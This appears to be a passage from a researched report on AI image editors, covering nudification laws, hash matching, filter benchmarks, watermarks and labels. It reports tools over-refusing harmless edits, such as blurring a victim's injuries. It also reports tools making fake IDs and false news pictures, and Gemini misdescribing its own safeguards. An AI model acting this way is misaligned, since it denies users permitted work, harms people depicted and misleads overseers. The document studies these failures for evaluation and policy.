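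This answers one complaint about the American Act, that it ignores the harm done before anyone publishes a picture. It also lets a court consider consent, which an editor's filter can't detect. But the police have to learn that the picture exists, and they may never find out if the maker doesn't share it.

### Hash matching

A removal request deals with one picture on one service, but the same picture may reappear elsewhere an hour later. Hash matching lets services recognise the copies. A simple version works like this:

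1. A program shrinks the known picture to a grid of grey pixels, nine across and eight down, which removes the fine detail.
2. It compares each pixel with its neighbour on the right and writes 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if not. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give a fingerprint of 64 bits.
3. The fingerprint goes on a list that services can share without sharing the picture.
4. When someone uploads a picture, the service calculates its fingerprint in the same way and compares it with every fingerprint on the list.
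5. If the upload is close enough to one of them, the service blocks it or sends it to a human reviewer.

"Close enough" means that few bits differ. For fingerprints $a$ and $b$, the number of differences is

$$d(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{64} |a_i - b_i|$$

Compressing or resizing a picture usually changes only a few bits of its fingerprint, so a service might accept matches with up to 10 differing bits. If the bits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, two such pictures would match by accident about once in 100 million comparisons. Checking each upload against a list of 2.7 million fingerprints, the size of the Internet Watch Foundation's, would then flag nearly 3% of innocent uploads. Working systems therefore need longer fingerprints or stricter limits.

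Hash matching can't stop a fresh edit, because nobody has added its fingerprint to the list of blocked images. If a man uses an AI editor to undress a colleague in a new photograph, the result matches nothing on the list, even if the service has blocked ten earlier fakes of her. The fake may well resemble the original photograph, since the background is the same, but listing the original would block her harmless picture too.

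In 2025 Ofcom, the British regulator, proposed that services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. In September 2026 it warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). Such measures should help most when a picture circulates widely, but they do less for someone whose picture was sent to a single group chat, because the harm may be done before the picture is added to any list of hashes.

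### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota went the other way and restricted the tools. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let users "nudify" a picture, or do it for them. A service nudifies a picture if the result meets two conditions:

- it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show;
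- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

The law exempts tools that require "technical skill", meaning substantial skill and judgement by a human creator. It therefore allows Photoshop used by hand but not a one-sentence request to Grok. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. TechSpot reported that xAI calculated that 100,000 images could cost a company $50 billion, although that assumes the maximum penalty every time. People in the pictures can also sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

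The definition of intimate parts comes from the state's law on sexual crimes, which lists the genital area, groin, inner thighs, buttocks and breasts, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025). Replacing a dress with a bikini normally exposes the inner thighs, so this definition settles the question that the EU ban leaves open. Read literally, it is also broad enough that an editor could break the law by swapping a man's trousers for running shorts, and xAI argues that pictures of shirtless men could break it too.

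Most of the criticism concerns consent, which the law doesn't mention. Kathryn Tewson, a legal commentator whom Masnick quotes, pointed out that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a picture of herself in a sundress and asked it to show her in a bikini. She dislikes Musk and AI tools but doesn't think that edit should be illegal.

An exception for consent would cause a different problem, because an image editor can't check whether anyone has consented. Providers can follow a rule without this exception, but it also restricts everyone who wants to edit their own picture.

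The ban passed by 197 votes to one and took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued on 27 July and asked the court to suspend the law while the case continued. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the ruling.

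Masnick thought three months was an ordinary time to prepare such a case. In February, the same federal appeals court had cited delay in refusing to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, but the challenger there had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

On 2 October the appeals court suspended the undressing ban while it considers xAI's appeal. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider who is likely to win before they suspend a law, so the order is a mildly good sign for xAI, but it doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

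### The free-speech argument and the state's answer

xAI calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression". The word "content-based" matters because American courts apply their toughest test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of what it expresses. The state must then show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it. xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nudes of people who have not consented. It argues that laws against publishing them would restrict less speech.

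Critics of Minnesota's new ban can point to the state's existing law against sharing private sexual images without consent, which its Supreme Court upheld under strict scrutiny in 2020. In Techdirt, Masnick lists the limits that made that law constitutional, and the new ban lacks nearly all of them.

| Law | Who breaks it | Must consent be absent? | State of mind | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
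| Take It Down Act (fakes of adults) | Person who publishes the picture | Yes | Knowing | Matters of public concern |
| English creation offence | Person who makes or requests it | Yes | Intentional, with no reasonable belief in consent | Reasonable excuse |
| Minnesota's older law | Person who shares it | Yes | Intentional | Seven, including medicine, science and public interest |
| Minnesota's undressing ban | Service that lets a user make it | No | None stated | Tools that need technical skill |

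The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the ban regulates conduct, namely offering a tool with a certain feature, and that xAI isn't speaking when its users make pictures. The law would then face an easier test, which allows it to restrict some speech, but not substantially more than necessary. The weak point in this argument is that the law identifies the forbidden feature by what the pictures show, which is why xAI calls it content-based. A court could reasonably rule either way.

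On satire, the state points out that the law covers a picture only if a reasonable person would believe the body is real. Gizmodo reported that xAI's examples include a picture of two well-known politicians as sumo wrestlers. Nobody would think the match took place, but a viewer might still believe the bare chests are the politicians' own, and better editing tools will make that more likely. The state also says a satirist can use Photoshop, but that helps only satirists with the skill to use it, and a skilled retoucher can also use it to make a convincing fake nude.

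On consent, the state argues that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can simply take one. That argument works reasonably well for nudes, but less well for someone selling swimwear who uses an editor to avoid another photo shoot, or for a patient who wants to see the likely result of breast surgery.

xAI also has to overcome a procedural obstacle. It has asked the court to strike down the whole law, not just to protect particular pictures, so it must show that the unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. The state notes that xAI gave no figures for how many lawful pictures the ban would stop. Fake sexual pictures of real children, which the law also covers, have no First Amendment protection.

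### Catching users and removing pictures in time

Punishing users works only if someone can identify them. More than half of victims don't know who made the pictures of them, according to testimony the state cites. Experts told Michigan Public that such cases are increasingly hard to prosecute (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026). Users may also live in another country, beyond the reach of the victim's local police.

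xAI's own figures give an idea of the scale. The company said that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse. It also counted 244 arrests, or about one for every 287 reports. Some reports probably concern the same person, and arrests can come months later, so the true share of offenders whom police catch may be higher. Even so, police would need far more staff to pursue most of these reports.

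Supporters can fairly reply that it is hard to stay anonymous when misusing a hosted editor, because the provider has the request and the account details. Some arrests over Grok pictures began with reports from X. A criminal offence also covers someone who runs an open-weight editor at home, whom duties on hosted services would miss, but police then have no provider's records to start from.

Removal can also come too late. Mallory Jones said a man had posted fakes of her on several porn sites under her name, and that she didn't find out for more than seven months. By then, each had hundreds of thousands of views. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal deadline starts only when someone makes a valid request, so the Act would not have helped her during those months.

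Victims must do much of the work themselves. They have to find each copy, send a request to each platform, wait two days and then complain to the FTC if nothing happens. Megan Hurley was one of more than 80 women whose pictures one man had altered. She told Minnesota legislators that she missed two months of work and went into debt while she tried to recover and helped identify and notify the others. The state compares relying on removal to putting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

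Removing images also puts free speech at risk, because people can send false requests. A politician, for example, could send one to take down an embarrassing but genuine photograph. A valid request needs a signature, the picture's location, contact details and a good-faith statement that the person did not consent, according to Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*. The platform has two days to decide, and it risks $53,088 if it wrongly keeps the picture but loses almost nothing if it wrongly removes it. The Act gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to object. There seems to be no public count of false requests, so it is hard to say how common they are.

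Several of these weaknesses could be partly fixed without restricting the tools. Congress could penalise false requests and let users appeal, and platforms could share fingerprints so that a victim has to report a picture only once. States could also punish the act of making a picture, as England does. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5114* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would do so by making it a crime to nudify another person's image. None of these changes would stop a user who doesn't expect to be caught from making the first picture.

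## Can filters tell harmful edits from harmless ones?

An image editor can refuse to make a harmful picture, but only if its filter recognises the request as harmful. OpenAI trusts its filters to do this, and under the EU ban providers are expected to "reliably prevent" fake nudes. Sceptics expect filters to miss many harmful edits, or to refuse so many harmless ones that honest users suffer.

A useful test has to measure both how often a filter misses harmful edits and how often it blocks harmless ones. Many harmful requests are recognisable from the picture and the words, and researchers can measure how often filters catch those, but this can't settle the whole dispute because filters can't detect consent. The most direct attempt at such a test for image editors is EditSafetyBench, which Yang and colleagues published in November 2026.

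### EditSafetyBench

Yang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana) and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, as well as the hosted and local versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor. Their 660 pictures came from UnsafeBench, an existing collection of safe and unsafe pictures in 11 categories, including violence, hate, sexual content and politics. They took 30 safe and 30 unsafe pictures from each category. To avoid borderline cases, they scored the pictures with OpenAI's moderation tool, then chose the safe ones with the lowest scores and the unsafe ones with the highest.

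Every picture went to every editor with the same nine instructions:

- Three were neutral: improve the quality, adjust the brightness, or crop the picture.
- Three reduced the risk, for example by blurring private or harmful details.
- Three were harmful: make unsafe content more prominent, add some, or make it more persuasive.

That gave 5,940 pairs of picture and instruction, and 23,760 requests across the four systems. The instructions were worded the same for every picture, so any difference in how an editor treated safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures. The table shows the share of requests that each system blocked, counting the hosted Qwen editor's unexplained errors as blocks. "Harmless edits" are neutral edits of safe pictures and risk-reducing edits of any picture.

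| Type of request | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, any picture | 87.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe picture | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Harmless edits | 14.0% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0% |

Whether Gemini and GPT blocked an edit depended mainly on the wording of the instruction. Gemini blocked 86.9% of harmful instructions when the picture was safe and 87.3% when it was unsafe. The picture mattered more when the instruction was neutral. Gemini blocked 10.6% of these requests when the picture was safe and 24.2% when it was unsafe. GPT showed the same pattern. GPT also blocked one harmful instruction every time but allowed another a third of the time, although OpenAI's moderation tool had given both the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words triggered the block.

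The most obvious mistakes were blocked edits that would have made an unsafe picture less harmful. Gemini and GPT each blocked about 20% of these edits. A charity worker who wanted to blur a victim's injuries before publishing a photograph might therefore get a refusal.

### Ordinary photographs

Even the safe pictures in EditSafetyBench had themes close to a risk category, which made refusals more likely. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 200 ordinary photographs from MagicBrush, an image-editing research dataset. Gemini blocked only 3.6% of harmless edits to these photographs, and GPT 0.7%.

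The study compares those rates with the 14.0% and 11.5% in the table, but the table's figures include risk-reducing edits of unsafe pictures. For safe pictures alone, the study's results work out at 10.9% for Gemini and 7.0% for GPT. The drop is still large, which suggests that most people who edit holiday photographs would rarely be refused.

GPT's low rate came at a price, because it blocked only 68.5% of harmful instructions on the ordinary photographs. Gemini blocked 88.8%.

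### Differences between categories

All three hosted editors were much better at recognising sexual pictures than other unsafe ones. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of requests involving safe pictures in the sexual category and 14.8% of those involving unsafe ones. Gemini allowed 65.2% and 24.4%, respectively. Even the hosted Qwen editor, which let nearly everything else through, blocked 61.9% of requests involving unsafe sexual pictures. Companies have used nudity detectors for over a decade, which probably explains the difference.

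This caution also stopped useful edits. A third of the instructions reduced the risk, so an editor that allowed exactly those would have allowed 33.3% of requests. GPT allowed 14.8%, so it must have blocked more than half of the requests to blur or tone down an unsafe sexual picture.

GPT hardly distinguished between safe and unsafe pictures in the hate category, allowing 65.9% of requests for the safe ones and 68.1% for the unsafe ones. Each figure is based on only 30 pictures, so the small difference means little.

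GPT allowed 70.4% of requests for unsafe political pictures, and Gemini allowed 34.8%. This is the reverse of what the companies' written policies would suggest, since Yang and colleagues found that OpenAI's explicitly restricted political content and Google's did not mention it. A provider's policy may therefore be a poor guide to what its filter will block.

### Whether to block a neutral edit of an unsafe picture

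Yang and colleagues credit an AI editor for refusing to brighten or crop an unsafe picture, because a sharper copy of a sexual or hateful picture may spread further. They acknowledge that this is debatable. The counterargument is that the harmful content already exists, and a better crop may add no new harm.

Much depends on what "unsafe" means. UnsafeBench's categories follow a content policy that OpenAI used in 2022. The political category can include pictures of politicians, ballot boxes and protests, and the health category can include pictures of people who are ill. Photojournalists edit such pictures every day. An AI editor that refused to brighten a photograph of a protest would hinder their work, and that refusal would be harder to defend than refusing to sharpen a sexual picture of a stranger.

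The table's 24.2% and 22.4% figures combine these cases, so they are a poor measure of an editor's safety but better evidence of how little the filters used the picture. A filter may be right to ignore a protest photograph, but if it can't recognise a violent picture, it can't apply a stricter rule to it when the provider wants one.

### Limits of the benchmark

EditSafetyBench records whether an editor returned a picture, but not what the picture showed. If someone asks an editor to make the unsafe content in a picture of a garden more prominent, it may only improve the look of the garden. Some of the harmful requests that got through may therefore have produced harmless pictures.

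The fixed instructions also make the test easier in one respect, because the harmful ones openly ask for unsafe content, unlike "Put her in a bikini", the typical request in the Grok episode. The test did not record whether a real person had consented, so the 87.1% does not measure how often Gemini would stop a man from undressing a colleague in a photograph.

The versions are also old. Google and OpenAI have since released several newer image models, and OpenAI's may well do better now that the company checks the picture and the words together.

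### What the rates mean for a million requests

Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose an editor receives a million requests and 1% of them are harmful (an assumed figure, since no provider has published the real share). Suppose also that its filter stops 87.1% of harmful requests, as Gemini did in the main test, and blocks 3.6% of harmless ones, as Gemini did with ordinary photographs.

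Of the 10,000 harmful requests, the filter stops 8,710 and lets 1,290 through. Of the 990,000 harmless ones, it refuses 35,640. The share of refusals that are correct is

$$\frac{8{,}710}{8{,}710 + 35{,}640} \approx 0.196$$

so about four in five refusals go to people who asked for nothing harmful.

A filter with GPT's refusal rates for ordinary photographs, 68.5% of harmful edits and 0.7% of harmless ones, would let 3,150 harmful edits through but refuse only 6,930 harmless ones. A filter with Gemini's rates would stop 1,860 more harmful edits but would mistakenly refuse 28,710 more harmless ones, or about 15 for each extra harmful edit stopped. That trade-off seems acceptable if the harmful edit is a fake nude and the refused user only has to try different wording. It is harder to justify if the harmful edit is a misleading advert. A provider can reasonably use a strict filter for sexual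 edits and a looser one for other edits.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of requests are harmful. At Gemini's rates, about 2% of refusals would be correct if one request in a thousand were harmful, and 73% if one in ten were. On X in early January, when more than half of Grok's pictures were sexualised, the harmful share was probably far above 1%, so relatively few of a strict filter's refusals would have been wrong.

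An older study, *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), also found a trade-off between the two mistakes. It tested several text-to-image systems on harmless and harmful prompts. Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Some systems refused a harmless prompt for a tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks in the video game Minecraft.

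The same study shows that refusals depend heavily on the provider's choices. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused 88% of harmless prompts in a category about private individuals when used through a ChatGPT web page, but 7.5% when used through the developer service.

### Tests by newsrooms and other researchers

Outside testers have mostly checked whether commercial tools will make false evidence. Many asked for new pictures instead of edits, so their results are only indirect evidence about editing. Testers also usually sent no harmless requests, so they didn't measure how often the tools wrongly refuse them.

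NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested Google's Nano Banana Pro soon after its release. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) reported in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* that the tool made a convincing picture for all 30 false claims they tried. In three cases it added persuasive details they had not requested, such as a real news presenter.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Claims, Credible Images*, ran a much larger test in October. They wrote 1,000 false claims about real people, places and organisations, and asked four generators to present each claim in ten formats, such as a newspaper page, a phone alert or an official document. Success rates ranged from 55.8% for Nano Banana 2 to 89.4% for Grok. The failures include pictures that didn't express the claim properly as well as refusals, so the refusal rates were lower than the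 failure rates.

When the researchers asked directly, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false, yet both still illustrated most of them. Ye and colleagues conclude that the filters check what a picture shows, not what it claims. An image of a newspaper page, for example, shows nothing forbidden even if its headline is false. The researchers propose having the model check the claim before illustrating it. That would probably help less with Grok and ByteDance's Seedream, which recognised only 58% and 46% of the claims as false.

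Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, described a similar gap in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The chatbots his team tested disputed every election conspiracy theory, but every image tool made at least some deceptive pictures about elections.

Refusals to make fake pictures of real people varied by company. In NewsGuard's February 2026 test, Grok made fake photographs of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein with each of the five politicians requested, while Gemini made four and declined the one with Donald Trump, according to Geo News' *AI tools fabricate Epstein images 'in seconds', says study*. ChatGPT refused to make any, DW reported. But ChatGPT did badly when the German newsroom CORRECTIV asked four chatbots for fake news posts based on eight false claims. In one case it objected to the request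 but made the picture anyway, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*. ChatGPT would imitate German news outlets but not the New York Times or the BBC.

Some of this permissiveness is deliberate. For CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), researchers asked six tools to show 15 public figures at a protest. Grok allowed all 15 and ChatGPT allowed about half. OpenAI had loosened its rules on public figures earlier that year, so ChatGPT's filter may have worked as intended.

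Identity cards are a clearer test, and they involve real editing. For *We tested four AI models on fake IDs*, Abrar uploaded sample cards from Bangladesh, Malaysia and Arizona and asked for new photographs and personal details. Gemini and Grok complied without a warning. ChatGPT refused to change the names on the Bangladeshi card but later changed some of them anyway. Claude altered the Bangladeshi card but warned that forgery was illegal, and it refused to make cards for Trump or Malaysia's prime minister. When Abrar later asked Gemini whether it would make a fake card, it said it would "strictly refuse", so a chatbot's description of its own safeguards is poor evidence of what it will do.

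Other tests found the same weakness. The detection company AI or Not tried 75 times to get fake identity documents from 16 models and succeeded 92% of the time, according to Biometric Update's *16 major AI image models found vulnerable to synthetic ID generation*. The company sells a remedy for the problem, but newsrooms without that interest got similar results. ChatGPT made plausible fake receipts in Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool* (2025). A reporter used Images 2.0 to make more than 100 fraudulent pictures, including prescriptions and bank alerts, for The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026). Neither newsroom said how many requests failed.

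| Test | Request | Attempts per tool | Share produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomnalez and Rubinson | False news claims | 30 | Nano Banana Pro 100% |
| Ye and colleagues | False claims in ten formats | 10,000 | Grok 89.4%, GPT-Image-2 77.0%, Seedream 73.2%, Nano Banana 2 55.8% |
| Geo News | Politicians with Epstein | 5 | Grok 100%, Gemini 80% |
| CJR | Public figures at a protest | 15 | Grok 100%, ChatGPT about half |
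| Biometric Update | Fake identity documents | 75 across 16 models | 92% overall |

Most of these requests were plain ones, and people who deliberately try to evade the filters get even more through.

Filters seem to do better with sexual requests, as they did in EditSafetyBench. In June 2026 WIRED took sexualised prompts about celebrities that Grok had carried out and tried them on other chatbots. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Gemini blocked one and carried out another, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

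A forged receipt is harder for a filter to classify because the same edit can have an honest purpose. In TechRadar's *I tried to use ChatGPT to create fake evidence*, a reporter had ChatGPT replace the sunglasses in a holiday photograph with purple Ray-Bans. The edit could be for fun or for a fraudulent sale. ChatGPT refused only when the reporter asked for a fake sales listing, which made the purpose clear.

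### A more decisive test

A better test would start with requests that people really make. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) came close to this for political pictures in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*. They turned media references to the candidates into prompts and sent them to three platforms every week for the last three months of the campaign. For photo editing, the best source would be a random sample of requests from a provider's records, which outside researchers can't get without the provider's help.

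Graders would then have to examine the edited pictures as well as the filter's decisions. *UniSAFE* (2026), another safety benchmark, has an AI grader compare the edited picture with the original and look for harmful content that the edit introduced. Using this comparison on the edits that a filter allowed would distinguish the nicer picture of a garden from a fake nude.

The grader can't see consent or purpose either, so researchers could contact a sample of users, and where possible the people in their photographs, to learn who had agreed and what the users meant to do with the results. This would show how many harmful requests look exactly like harmless ones. Better filters could solve more of the problem if there are few such requests.

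The sample would have to be large, because at the rates in the million-request example, only about 13 of every 10,000 edits the filter allowed would be harmful.

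## Do marks reach viewers and change what they believe?

When a filter lets a deceptive edit through, viewers have to judge the picture for themselves. A mark can help them only if the editor applies it, it survives posting, the social network shows a label, and the label changes what people think. Researchers have tested the first three steps by posting AI-made files and recording what happened to them, and the last by running experiments on viewers.

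### Which tools apply a mark

As of September 2025, only Google, Meta and Amazon were known to have deployed invisible watermarks, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). They are more common now. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools and found machine-readable marks in 15. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark. Files from OpenAI and the video company Runway carried Google's SynthID watermark, as Google's own did.

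Tools don't all use the same marks. In March 2026 Indicator reported that Meta did not seem to add C2PA records to pictures made on its meta.ai site, although the company sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta used a metadata field from the IPTC instead. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these pictures, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

These results cover well-known hosted tools, not open-weight editors that people run at home.

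### What survives posting

Rijsbosch and colleagues posted their files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, then downloaded what they could and checked it again for marks. Most of the original marks were gone. Those that survived were signals that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read, as one would expect if watermarks in the pixels survive better than metadata. The researchers could download still pictures only from TikTok and X, and did not report survival rates.

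Real cases also suggest that watermarks can survive being shared online. Fact-checkers found SynthID in the false satellite picture of the base in Qatar and in the edited photograph of Sarah Pochin after both had spread. But cases in which a watermark disappeared go unreported, so these two don't show how often watermarks survive.

The most precise figures still come from Google's own tests, in which Gowal and colleagues found that SynthID-O survived ordinary changes such as compression in more than 99% of pictures. Those tests did not include posting pictures to social networks. Rijsbosch and colleagues did not test cropped copies or screenshots, which are common ways of passing a picture on. All these results apply mainly to people who don't try to remove or forge a mark, since someone determined can do either.

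### How many posts get a label

Three audits have tested whether social networks label AI-made files. All three used pictures and videos generated from scratch, so they provide only indirect evidence about edited photographs.

| Audit | Date | Files posted | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator | March 2026 | More than 200 pictures and videos on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
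| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 61% overall: Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

The 61% reflects failures at any of the first three steps. Without the Luma files, which had no machine-readable mark, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. Most of the failures therefore happened after the tool had marked the file. TikTok, for instance, labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, though both carried C2PA records. For still pictures, the platforms labelled 16 of 27 uploads.

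Instagram seems to have become much better at labelling AI-made pictures. In March it labelled 15 of Indicator's 105 pictures, which came from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September it labelled all five files that Rijsbosch and colleagues had made with tools from those companies. Five files are too few to estimate a rate, but this result would be surprising if Instagram still labelled only one in seven. Indicator also found that the upload device affected whether a picture was labelled, so a different set-up may explain part of the change.

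Even when a platform adds a label, people may not see it. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. In one collection of posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible straight away.

Labels were rarer on realistic fakes that were already circulating. The researchers collected posts with keywords such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and examined 400 by hand. They judged 43 to be deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform's AI label. With so few posts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 47%. The sample was mostly videos. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The rate may be lower than in the upload test because some people use tools that add no marks, or remove the marks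 before posting.

Platforms could also rely on users to declare AI-made pictures, but in August X did not require users to label their posts, and Instagram required labels for realistic video and audio but not for still pictures. Since then, X has begun testing automatic detection and tagging of AI-made posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Instagram is putting more responsibility on the people who post (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). All three audits also came before 2 December, when the EU's marking duty began to apply to existing editors.

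### What a label does to belief and sharing

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran the largest experiments on labels for AI-made pictures, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025). They showed 7,579 Americans a social media post with a misleading AI-made picture that had circulated. Some people saw the post without a label, and others saw it with one of several labels. Everyone said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

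Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 40th percentile. The wording made some difference:

| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
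|---|---|---|
| Generated using AI | First | −0.14 |
| Altered, manipulated or fabricated | First | −0.27 |
| False, according to fact-checkers | First | −0.23 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead people | Second | −0.28 |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead people | Second | −0.34 |

The effects on sharing were weaker. Across all labels, people's stated likelihood of sharing fell by 0.15 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. A label that mentioned only AI generation had little effect on sharing. People may share a picture because it is funny or supports their side, whether or not they believe it.

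Stronger wording seems to work better, but a platform can't automatically add "could mislead people" to every marked picture, since many marked edits are harmless. The platform would also need a fact-checker, or something similar, to judge the picture's claim.

### Pictures without a label

Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading AI-made pictures, so they could not find out whether labels affect trust in other posts. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this by surveying 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each person judged the claims in 24 posts. Half the posts used real photographs and half used AI-made pictures, and half the claims with each kind of picture were true. One group saw no labels. A second saw the label "AI-Generated" on every AI-made picture. In a third group, one in three posts was wrongly labelled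 or wrongly left unlabelled.

People judged false claims with AI-made pictures correctly 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not, a real but small gain of 2.8 percentage points. But labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real, unlabelled photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI-made pictures. Participants seemed to treat a label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

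The researchers also measured how well people could separate true claims from false ones overall:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of true claims that someone believed, $F$ is the share of false claims they believed, and $z$ converts each share to a position on a bell curve. Someone who only guesses scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no leaning towards "true" or "false", that is a fall from about 59% correct to 58%. The drop is tiny and only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm, but it does not suggest that they help people tell true claims from false ones.

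The side effects depend on the mix of posts, which was artificial. True news stories rarely come with realistic AI-made pictures (the researchers had to write captions for those posts themselves), so the side effect on such posts might matter less on a real feed. The effect on real photographs with false captions may matter more, since those posts are common.

Unlabelled fakes are a particular worry because platforms miss so many of them. Suppose a platform labels a share $L$ of false AI-made pictures. Each label raises the share of correct judgements by $g$ points, while the presence of labels elsewhere lowers it by $h$ points for the fakes that have none. The average change is

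$$\Delta = L\,g - (1-L)\,h$$

With $g = 2.8$ and a third of fakes labelled, labelling does more harm than good if $h$ exceeds about 1.4 points. If platforms labelled 90% of fakes, $h$ would have to exceed 25 points, so labels are much safer when coverage is high. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found evidence that people rely on a missing label in this way, but the size of $h$ on a real social network is unknown.

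Viewers find it hard to correct for a wrong label. Participants in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) could not reliably tell from a face alone whether AI had made it, so they had little basis for judging whether a label was right.

### Influence after people know a picture is false

People can believe a label that says a picture is fake and still be influenced by the picture. The best evidence comes from videos. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 people in total. Participants watched a video of someone confessing to taking a bribe, or of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Some first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake".

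In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and the fake video and agreed afterwards that it was fake. Of these, 28 (54%) still concluded from the video that the man was guilty. Only 12% of people who saw a version with the confession obscured did so. In the other two experiments, 45% and 50% of those who knew the video was fake still relied on it.

The people and events were fictional, which may have inflated these figures, because participants might reasonably have treated the video as part of the story despite the warning. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 1,250 people in Britain and a different story. In a fake video, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" reduced the video's effect on judgements of guilt but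 did not eliminate it.

The influence may not last. In a study of political deepfakes described by PsyPost, fact-checks made people less likely to think the videos were real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The negative feelings had largely faded by the end of a week. A still picture may have less effect than a spoken confession, so the video results are better evidence that fakes can influence people in this way than of how strongly an edited photograph would.

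### Spotting edits without a mark

Without a mark, viewers have to rely on their own eyes or on detection software. Studies disagree about how well people can spot AI-made pictures, largely because they test people on different pictures. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose 120 difficult pictures, and 165 people identified them correctly only 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a study of portraits analysed in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 1,667 people recognised 84.7% of the AI-made pictures and wrongly called 14.3% of the real photographs AI-made. People in their sixties did much worse, averaging 65.9% accuracy.

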